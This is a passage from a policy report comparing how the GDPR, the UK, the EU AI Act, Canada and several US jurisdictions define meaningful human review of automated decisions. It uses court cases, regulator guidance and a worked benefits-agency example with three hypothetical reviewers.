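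Hiding the score seems to conflict with the authority's demand that officials understand the selection. The agency could satisfy both aims by teaching advisers how the rules work in general while withholding each customer's score. It could also reveal the reason for the selection after the adviser has recorded a first view.

Many agencies believed that selection did not influence how their staff assessed a file, since it only determined which files they opened. Research on anchoring gives reason to doubt this when staff know that a file is high-risk. One interviewee described another effect, which can occur even when inspectors don't see a score. If a profile is very good at finding offenders, inspectors see almost nobody else and start to expect an offence in every file. The interviewee's agency also selects people at random, although this costs more.

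A few agencies had changed the job itself. One used to give staff a fixed series of steps after a selection and now lets them choose what to do next. Another hires decision-makers with more education than before because it wants them to think critically about the system's output. But some agencies pointed out that a person who must follow a decision tree without discretion adds very little, and that automating such a process can be fairer and produce fewer errors.

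Agencies did worse at telling people about risk selection. Their decisions did not mention that it had played a part, although a few agencies were working on this. A claimant who doesn't know about the selection can hardly argue that the official relied on it too much.

### Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on automated decisions about drivers for the taxi platforms Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software had profiled them, so the court had to decide which uses of the software affected them significantly.

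The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens drew several lessons from these rulings for its tax advice. Some of the automated decisions affected how much work drivers got, and therefore their income. Others involved serious accusations that could lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. The court also considered that the decisions followed one another, each with financial consequences, so small effects can add up. A decision in a driver's favour can still fall under Article 22, because the test is whether decisions of that kind can significantly affect people.

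In another ruling on the same day, the court considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that the staff's role had been much more than symbolic, and treated the closures as automated decisions. The court applied the 2018 guidelines' warning about sham reviewers by requiring a company that relies on human review to be able to show what the reviewers did.

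The Dutch regulator later fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case, which became public in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. A French human rights organisation passed the complaints to the French regulator, and the Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

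The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently blocked drivers whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It also found that Uber had since stopped the violations.

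Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, describes the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine. Uber called it disproportionate and said that its current policies include human review, let drivers contest a suspension, and no longer allow software alone to close an account permanently. Uber had appealed, and there was no final judgment as of October 2026.

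The authority found no human decision-maker, so the fine does not help define how much a reviewer must do. But it makes having no reviewer expensive, which adds to the incentive to appoint a token one.

### The Dutch tool: people and screens

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had tried to answer that question with its advice for organisations, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It published a consultation draft in March and the final version on 23 July. The draft groups the advice under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The final version kept this structure and still covers timing, workload and the authority to override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). That summary also lists AI literacy among the things an assessor needs, where the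 draft mentioned competence and a basic knowledge of statistics.

The text is guidance, although Digital Policy Alert writes that it "requires" and "mandates" these things. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, describes it as a set of examples and questions to help organisations. The regulator wrote in the draft that it was not a checklist and that the circumstances of each case are decisive. An organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring one of the suggestions, but it may find it harder to prove that its reviewers' involvement is meaningful.

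Under the first heading, "human", the draft advises organisations to let assessors consider facts that the algorithm lacks. An algorithm may treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or give the wrong result when an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. If assessors cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. The regulator accepts some limits on this freedom because requests for more information can be a burden and assessors have their own biases.

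Assessors should also be able to make the decision without the algorithm and understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results. In medicine, for example, one person may not be able to master both, so the draft suggests a team of subject specialists and colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm.

Knowledge may not be enough when an assessor's judgment is hard to put into words. The draft describes an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt this because an algorithm has given the applicant's cover letter a 9. To check whether people still use their own judgment, the regulator suggests asking them to make several decisions before the algorithm provides any input and then comparing the results. The draft presents this judgment-first procedure as an occasional test, not as a step in every case.

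The second heading, technology and design, includes the order in which assessors see data. What they see first can influence how they read the rest, so a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of a file may affect their judgment of everything below it. The order of the files matters too. If they are listed alphabetically by place, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer. The regulator asks organisations to consider these effects but doesn't prescribe an order. This caution is consistent with the mixed results of the experiments with judgment-first procedures.

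The draft also recommends putting scores in context, because a risk score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know how it compares with other people's scores. It warns against showing a fraud score in red, which can suggest that the person has already done something wrong.

To keep the work from becoming routine, an organisation could add control questions or vary how the output appears. For example, the screen might show "risk of burglary" or "risk of vandalism" instead of one general score. The regulator warns that a different presentation could change the decision, and two people with the same file should not get different results because their assessors saw different screens.

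A safer suggestion is to have assessors decide some cases without the algorithm and to mix randomly chosen cases with those the algorithm selected. Suppose the benefits agency adds 170 random unflagged claims to its caseworker's 170 flagged ones. About four of the added claims would be improper, because the tool missed 20 improper claims among the 830 it did not flag. The share of improper claims among those the caseworker reviews would fall from 47% to about 25%, and a caseworker who could not see which claims the tool had flagged would have to read them to decide. The agency would also learn roughly how many improper claims the tool misses. But the caseworker would have twice as much to read, and about 166 people with proper claims would wait longer for their money.

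### The Dutch tool: process and governance

The third category is process, which includes the timing of human involvement. The regulator distinguishes an algorithm that delivers a complete outcome from one that supplies information on part of a decision. If an algorithm labels a pupil a "slacker", the teacher can only check that conclusion, but if it provides several facts about the pupil, the teacher draws the conclusion. A check at the end can still be meaningful if it is thorough and the assessor can change the result.

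The draft sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision. It advises organisations to check how many cases assessors handle in a day and whether they have targets, and to go through the process with assessors several times to see how long a decision takes. A regulator could not easily enforce this advice, since an organisation can always say its decisions are simple.

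The advice on authority covers more than the formal power to override. In one example, a manager can see that an automatic warning about poor performance is linked to the wrong employee, but has never been shown how to correct the system. In another, from the Polish job centres, a trainer warned advisers not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The regulator recommends that organisations still check the quality of assessors' work, but don't punish them for an honest mistake when they go against the algorithm. This would reduce the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess modelled.

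In its last category, governance, the Dutch regulator asks the organisation to keep responsibility for the result rather than pass it on to the assessor. The organisation should write down its policy, involve assessors in the design, and test the algorithm with them before using it. The test should show how much time assessors need, what they don't know and which facts the algorithm leaves out. Green wanted to make such tests a condition of using an algorithm, whereas the Dutch regulator only advises them.

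Once the system is running, the organisation can count overrides, but the regulator treats the count only as a starting point for investigation. It also suggests planting errors, which it calls "mystery shopping". Complaints and objections provide further information. The regulator adds that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm, so how an organisation explains the monitoring matters.

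The tool covers nearly everything a process rule could govern, but it sets no minimum standard, so an organisation could answer every question honestly and still not know whether its reviewers' involvement is meaningful. The regulator based the draft on the 2018 guidelines, academic research, some court decisions and its staff's experience. It did not test whether organisations that follow the draft make better decisions. The regulator also warned that so many questions about the reviewer can distract from a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical no matter who makes it.

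### The UK permits more automation

The UK has instead replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, and do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation no longer needs consent, a contract or a law to make most significant decisions by software alone, but it must provide safeguards.

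Two restrictions remain, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. To make an automated decision using especially sensitive data, such as health data, an organisation needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority. Organisations also may not justify an automated decision by a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law approves in advance. In other cases, they must tell people about the decision and let them give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

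The new law also defines the boundary. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament thereby put into the statute a standard that had previously existed only in guidance, but it left the word "meaningful" to be filled in. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO says that a person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
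- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

A person must do this for every decision. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a caseworker at the benefits agency read only 17 of the 170 flagged claims and the agency automatically refused the other 153, those refusals would be solely automated, however well the caseworker had read the 17.

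Not every automatic result counts as a decision by the system. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards to accept, and its software merely applies that rule when it rejects a card. By contrast, a letting platform's software makes a decision when it assesses a person's payment record and behaviour to determine whether they can rent. The distinction could be hard to apply to a benefits system that combines fixed income rules with a prediction of fraud.

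These criteria resemble the Dutch advice but are much shorter. None of them covers the order in which the reviewer sees the file and the score, or the number of cases per day. The Dutch draft gives organisations more practical help in making a review meaningful.

### What British employers were doing

The ICO had a good chance to apply its standard when it studied recruitment. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily told it about their automated hiring tools (Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives the number as 30). The ICO reports its findings in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on recruitment.

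Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. The tools scored candidates' written applications or skills tests, and hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went on to the next stage. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers. The employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

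In one case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone and has access to all the answers, but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

A description of the procedure, or even proof of training, is not enough to show meaningful human involvement, because the same manager can give meaningful attention to one candidate and none to the next. Binns and Veale had warned of such uneven review. An auditor would have to check separately how managers handled low-scoring candidates, because an average for all candidates would hide the problem.

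The ICO concluded that many employers were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. The employers were volunteers, not a random sample, so the study cannot show how common the practice is in Britain. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37% of 1,000 recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

Employers can now lawfully either have a person properly consider every candidate, or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. This ought to make sham reviewers less attractive, because employers no longer need them to avoid a prohibition. But the safeguards cost money, so employers still save money by describing an automated process as decision support.

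The second option may protect candidates less, because a right to human intervention after the decision helps only those who use it, and rejected candidates may prefer to apply elsewhere.

The same classification problem makes official statistics hard to interpret. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised data reported automated decision-making in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. In a separate government survey of businesses that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% said they did so significantly. The recruitment findings give reason to doubt such answers, because most of those employers also believed that their reviewers were meaningfully involved.

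The consultation on the British guidance closed on 29 May, but the guidance was still forthcoming in November, according to the ICO. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a separate code of practice, which lawyers expected later in the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

### Proposals to change Article 22

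In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The change is part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The three existing grounds of contract, law and consent would remain, but an organisation could rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the decision. This would settle a long-running doubt about when automation is "necessary" for a contract.

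This would loosen the rule less than the British reform did, because an organisation would still need one of the three grounds. It would matter most to companies such as lenders. A benefits agency usually has no contract with its claimants, so it would still need a law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree to the proposal. In October 2026, Rijo still described Article 22 as the provision that restricts automated decisions in the EU.

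## 2024 onwards: statutes and directives that prescribe the steps

Under Article 22 and its UK successor, the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in each decision. Several newer laws also cover decisions that people make with an algorithm's help, so an agency cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer. Most also address who the reviewer should be and what that person may change. Few specify how the official must handle a case, and lawmakers have postponed or replaced some of the most detailed laws and directives.

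### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government took this approach in 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that an institution uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. It applies even where "an officer makes the final decision", according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive therefore covers a fraud flag that a caseworker is free to ignore.

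The directive is an instruction to federal institutions, not a statute. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into use, and publish the result. The assessment is a weighted questionnaire about the system's design, data, type of decision and likely effects. The score places the system at one of four levels, from little impact (I) to very high impact (IV), and the level determines which safeguards the institution needs. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, putting those safeguards in place does not lower the level.

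The 2023 version of the directive contains these requirements, among others:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human part in each decision | None | None | Specific points for intervention; a person makes the final decision | As level III |
| Expert review before use | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and completed courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
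| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the institution | Treasury Board |

An institution can replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent, hold senior staff more accountable and strengthen testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft of the changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would require the impact assessment to be approved as well as completed and published.

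At levels III and IV, the rule still does little more than require a human to make the final decision. The 2023 text does not specify what should happen at the "intervention points". Reviewer A, the caseworker in the invented benefits agency who accepts every flag, makes every final decision and so appears to comply.

The directive's requirements are stricter for the institution's work before any caseworker opens a file. Staff must test the data and the model for unintended bias, and outside experts must review the system. If a supplier owns the software, the government keeps the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. Such a contract term might have made it possible to answer the questions about COMPAS that Wisconsin's justices put to both sides in *Loomis*.

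This is part of what Green later proposed as institutional oversight. But the Treasury Board, not the public or an elected assembly, gives the approval at level IV, and the 2023 text requires tests of the software but not of officials using it.

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. The European Commission published draft guidance on this category in May 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because such involvement cannot change the system's purpose.

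Article 14 deals with human oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint it in full. It is mainly a rule for the provider, the company or body that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

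- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Most of this resembles the data regulators' advice, though the reference to automation bias is more unusual. The European Commission had warned in 1992 that officials might defer to a computer, but the directive it was drafting did not require anyone to counteract this. Article 14 refers to the problem by name and makes the supplier partly responsible for it.

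However, Article 14 only requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of a tendency to over-rely on the tool. A notice on the screen might be enough to comply, although the bias can persist even after training. The article also mentions only over-reliance. A reminder not to trust the tool too much doesn't help a caseworker who already distrusts it, or who follows it only when it confirms a stereotype.

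All five items concern what the overseer is able to do. Reviewer A could understand the tool, know about automation bias, have the authority to overturn flags, and still accept all 170 of them.

The supplier may build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the agency to carry out. Measures of the second kind could prescribe the decision process. For example, a supplier might instruct caseworkers to read the claimant's documents before opening the score. The agency would then have a legal reason to follow that sequence, because the act requires it to use the system according to the supplier's instructions. But suppliers may not write such instructions, because a tool that needs slow and careful handling is harder to sell.

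### Two people for a biometric match

The one precise step in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, which includes recognising strangers' faces from a distance. The user may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Because both people must confirm the match, either can block it. Suppose each wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they will confirm 16 out of 100 false matches instead of 40, and 81 out of 100 true matches instead of 90. That is a sensible trade-off if a wrong match can lead to an arrest. The benefit shrinks if both people look at the same pair of photographs and find the same resemblance convincing, which the word "separately" does not rule out.

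EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement for police work, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This exception is broad, since these are probably the fields in which public authorities have most use for the technology. The London officers described in Green's survey accepted far too many facial recognition matches, which suggests that the police need the check at least as much as anyone else.

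Article 26 adds limits on searches of recorded material for a suspect or convicted person. Police must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, for authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a suspect for the first time from objective facts. They may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. The word "solely" again leaves unclear how much other evidence is enough.

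### The agency's duties

Crootof and colleagues objected that the 2021 draft of the AI Act left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The final act partly meets this objection. Under *Article 26*, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

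"Support" could include time. If a benefits agency gives a trained caseworker three minutes to check each flag, a regulator could argue that the caseworker lacks the support needed. But the article sets no minimum time, and it lets the agency organise its staff and activities as it chooses when it carries out the supplier's oversight measures.

The agency must also:

- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
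- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the supplier and the regulator if it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk covered by the act
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

A public authority may not use a high-risk system that must be registered in the EU's database but isn't. This rule gives outsiders a chance to find out that a tool exists. Claimants at the Dutch agencies that Drouen and colleagues studied had little way of knowing this.

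The logs are less useful for judging the reviewer. The system generates them, so they might show that it flagged a claim at 10:02 and that an official confirmed the flag at 10:03, but not which documents the official read or what the official thought before seeing the flag. A one-minute interval may arouse suspicion, but a fifteen-minute interval could mean either that the official reviewed the claim carefully or that they spent the time on something else.

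### Postponed to 2027 and beyond

Agencies were due to apply these duties from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that the EU published an amendment that delayed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as those for benefits, policing and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

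Older systems may have much longer to comply. If a supplier put a tool on the market before the new date, the rules generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Copies of the same model sold after that date also count as old systems. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A benefits agency with an unchanged fraud tool could therefore wait until six years after the act entered into force.

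The European Union explained the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements such as "effective" human oversight before anyone had agreed how to show compliance.

The amendment also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change matters less for people formally assigned to oversee high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires them to have competence and training.

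### Two American memoranda

In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for US federal agencies using AI tools that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 2024 to adopt the practices or, in most cases, stop using the tool. They had to test the tool in realistic conditions, train operators to interpret its output and counter automation bias, and provide additional human oversight for decisions that could significantly affect someone. For tools that affected rights, agencies also had to look for discrimination, notify people of decisions against them and give them access to review by a person. Where practicable, people could opt out of the AI in favour of a human alternative.

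The next administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, whose title begins "Accelerating Federal Use of AI". The new memorandum combined the two categories of tool into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to document that they followed its minimum practices. These still include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum dropped the separate practices for tools that affect rights, including the right to opt out.

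The change is smaller for the caseworker than for the claimant. Both memoranda require trained operators and suitable human intervention, but neither specifies what an operator must read or in what order. Both allow an agency's chief AI officer to waive a minimum practice after a written assessment. They bind agencies as instructions within the executive branch, so a new administration can replace them without congressional approval, as happened in 2025.

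### New York and Virginia

New York's legislature tried to put a similar rule into statute. The act the governor signed in December 2024 barred state agencies from using automated systems in decisions on public benefits, or in other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, unless the systems were under continuing "meaningful human review". The reviewer had to understand the system's risks, limits and functions, be trained to use it, and have authority to approve, deny or change a decision. Agencies also had to assess each system's accuracy and fairness before using it and at least every two years afterwards.

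The New York legislature amended the act within months, shifting much of the act's focus to an inventory of state AI systems and disclosure of the tools agencies use in employment decisions. The definition of review is therefore better evidence of what lawmakers wanted in 2024 than of what binds a caseworker there now. Even the original definition covered the reviewer's qualifications but contained little about the review itself, so Reviewer A could have met it after a training course.

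Virginia's 2025 rule on AI in criminal justice permits tools to supply recommendations and predictions, but requires the judge or other responsible official to make the decision on matters such as pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing and parole. A party can challenge the use of a tool through any objection the law already allows.

The 2025 rule restates a human-in-the-loop mandate. Virginia's judges already made the sentencing decisions when they received risk scores, but they had no instructions on how to weigh a high score against a reason for leniency such as youth, and the rule does not provide any.

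### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has given one of the clearest accounts of what a person must do. Under its regulations, a person counts as involved in a decision only if that person:

- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
- has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

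All three parts of the definition are necessary. Reviewer A fails the second part even with full training and authority. Reviewer B, who overturns flags at random, fails it too. Reviewer C, who reads each file, passes. The definition gives a better result than the EU's Article 14 alone, because it covers what the reviewer does as well as what the reviewer could do.

The regulations bind businesses, not government agencies. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a loan, a home or a job, must notify the person beforehand, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, offer a way to opt out. A business whose staff meet the three-part definition avoids these duties, because the regulations do not count its system as "automated decisionmaking technology". As under Article 22 and the UK's Articles 22A to 22D, a business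 therefore saves money if it can describe its reviewers as involved, though the definition's precision should make a false description easier to disprove.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). In 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower act, introduced on May 1 and passed on May 12. The Senate's final vote was 34 to 1. The governor signed the act on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

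The new act covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in fields including employment, housing, lending, insurance, and public benefits. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The act can therefore cover a tool even when a person makes every decision, which is the main difference from California's rules.

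The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines "meaningful human review" in unusual detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must:

- consider "relevant, available primary evidence"
- have training in conducting the review
- not "default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

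The requirement to consider primary evidence prescribes a step in the decision process. In Robodebt, that evidence was payslips, which could have exposed the error. The word "available" weakens the rule a little, since a reviewer may not have to obtain a payslip that is missing from the file.

The ban on defaulting to the output is harder to apply, because a reviewer may agree with an accurate tool nearly every time and still judge each case independently. To show that its reviewers judged independently, an organisation would have to record which evidence they examined. The act requires it to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years, but does not list a reviewer's notes among its examples.

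A person also gets the review only after an adverse outcome, on request, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so an organisation could argue that the act doesn't cover a tool for detecting improper claims. The act also defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which fits an insurer or a contractor much more naturally than a state benefits office.

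Draft rules in Colorado may soon clarify some of these questions. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed them on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. Byte Back writes that the draft contains detailed standards for meaningful review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) highlights the independence of the process and the reviewer's authority to override. The act requires the attorney general to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act's duties begin. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a court challenge by the AI company xAI could delay that date.

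Colorado's lawmakers dropped a broad duty of care and, in the same act, defined human review more precisely. Reforms of this kind loosen some rules while tightening others.

### The rules side by side

The table compares these rules on the seven points a process rule can govern. A dash means the rule sets no specific requirement for the review on that point. The Canadian row uses the 2023 text, and the New York row uses the act as the governor first signed it.

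| Rule | Who reviews | What they see, and when | What they must consider | Power to depart | Reasons | Record | Later checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, level III | Trained official | System documentation | – | Makes the final decision | Client gets an explanation of a refusal | Documented decisions | Scheduled monitoring of outcomes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained person with authority and support | What they need to interpret the output | – | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | – | Automatic logs, usually at least six months | Monitoring by the agency |
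| US memorandum, 2025 | Trained operator | – | – | Suitable human intervention | – | Impact assessment | Continuing monitoring |
| New York, 2024 | Trained person who understands the system | – | – | Approve, deny or change | – | Impact assessment | New assessment every two years |
| Virginia, 2025 | Judge or other responsible official | – | – | Makes the decision | – | – | Existing legal objections |
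| California | Person who can interpret the output | The output | Output and other relevant information | Make or change the decision | – | Risk assessment | Periodic review of that assessment |
| Colorado | Designated, trained person | Intended use, limits, kinds of data, principal factors | Relevant, available primary evidence | Approve, modify or override | Affected person gets a plain description of the tool's role | Compliance records for three years | Enforcement by the attorney general |

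Lawmakers agree most on the reviewer's power to depart from the recommendation, which appears in every row. Most rows also include training. These two items are the easiest to put into a job description.

No rule in the table specifies whether the official should see the file or the recommendation first. That may be wise, since judgment-first procedures improved accuracy so little in experiments. But the rules also set no limit on the number of cases, and they don't require planted test cases or a reason for agreeing with the recommendation. The data regulators' advice covers these matters much more fully, but it isn't binding.

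### Who has to comply

Most of these duties fall on organisations. Article 26 of the AI Act, the Canadian directive, the OMB memoranda and the New York act bind agencies or those who run them, and California's regulations bind businesses. Suppliers have duties under Article 14 of the AI Act and under Colorado law, which requires developers to give their customers any applicable instructions for human review. Canada imposes duties on suppliers only through its contracts with them.

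Virginia's rule is the only one in the table addressed directly to the individual decision-maker, and all it requires is that the person make the decision. Colorado's definition describes how a reviewer should behave, but the attorney general would act against the organisation, not the reviewer, if the reviewer failed to follow it.

An official who approves flags without reading them usually breaks no personal duty under these rules, though their employer may be found in breach. There is good reason to place the duty on the employer. A law that penalised caseworkers for mistaken overrides would increase the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess modelled. An organisation can also change things that a caseworker can't, such as the number of files each person handles per day.

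The rules differ in how far they go beyond requiring a human in the loop. Virginia's goes no further. Canada's requires a human to make the final decision and adds checks on the software. The 2025 memorandum and the New York act add training and assessments. The AI Act goes further by specifying what the overseer must be able to do. Only California and Colorado describe what the reviewer must do with the evidence, and both wrote their rules mainly for businesses.

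### One flagged claim in Canada and Colorado

A claimant whose claim the tool wrongly flagged would have different experiences under Canada's directive and Colorado's act. Suppose that the invented benefits agency's tool is at level III under Canada's directive, that Colorado's act binds the agency, and that the tool assesses eligibility, so the act's exclusion for fraud prevention does not apply.

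In Canada, an official must make the final decision before the agency may refuse the claim, whether or not the claimant asks for this. The official must have completed training courses, but the directive does not require the official to open the claimant's bank statements. If the official refuses the claim, the agency must give the claimant a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made.

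In Colorado, the agency could let the software refuse the claim at once. The agency would have to give notice that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of the refusal, describe the tool's role in plain language and explain the claimant's rights. An official would review the case only if the claimant asked. That official would have to look at the bank statements or other primary evidence, and could not uphold the refusal merely because the tool had flagged the claim.

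Canada's rule thus covers more people, though Colorado's requires more of the official. Which rule protects more claimants depends on how many ask for a review. The agency's tool wrongly flags 90 claims. If 27 of those claimants ask for a review in Colorado, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, as Reviewer C does, about 16 get their money and 74 do not. If Reviewer C handles every flag in Canada, only 36 of the 90 claims stay refused. If Reviewer A handles them, all 90 stay refused.

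Colorado's more exacting review might correct more than 60% of the errors that reach it. But even a perfect reviewer would need requests from 54 of the 90 claimants to match Reviewer C in Canada. People who have lost their income, or who don't understand the letter, may be among the least likely to request a review. A combined rule would require a person to consider the primary evidence before every refusal, and the agency would have to pay for the extra hours.

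### Checklists and measured performance

A regulator who visits the agency needs a way to find out whether its oversight works. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches, which they treat as the ends of a range.

One way to audit human oversight is with a checklist. An auditor asks whether the overseer has learned about automation bias, whether the training covered the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and familiar, and small organisations know what to prepare. But an overseer can satisfy every item without catching any errors. The list can also grow without end, because an auditor could ask about ever more specific skills, working hours or screen layouts.

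The other approach is to measure what overseers achieve. Researchers could have staff monitor a system for a set period and count how many faulty outputs the staff notice and correctly override. They could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output, to see which works best. These studies produce evidence about effectiveness, but they take time and expertise to run. Results from hiring may not apply to policing, or even to the next version of the same software.

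Suppose all three reviewers in the benefits agency have completed the training and have authority to overturn a flag.

| Reviewer | Checklist | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: accepts every flag | Passes | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| B: overturns 20% at random | Passes | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| C: reads each file | Passes | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

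The last column is a simple measure of whether a reviewer can tell wrong flags from right ones. It is zero for a reviewer who accepts every flag and for one who decides at random. A test that counted only the errors caught would have rated Reviewer B above Reviewer A.

Such a test can be small. With 20 wrong flags and 20 right ones, Reviewer C's difference of 50 points would have a margin of error of about 25 points, which is usually enough to distinguish C from the other two. At fifteen minutes a file, the test would take ten hours. Reducing the margin to ten points would take roughly 250 files and more than 60 hours, so an agency could not easily compare two fairly good reviewers or set a precise pass mark.

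None of the laws sets a numerical standard for oversight either. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". Reviewer C corrects most of the wrong flags but still wrongly refuses 36 people, and regulators might disagree about whether that is effective oversight or a reason to withdraw the tool.

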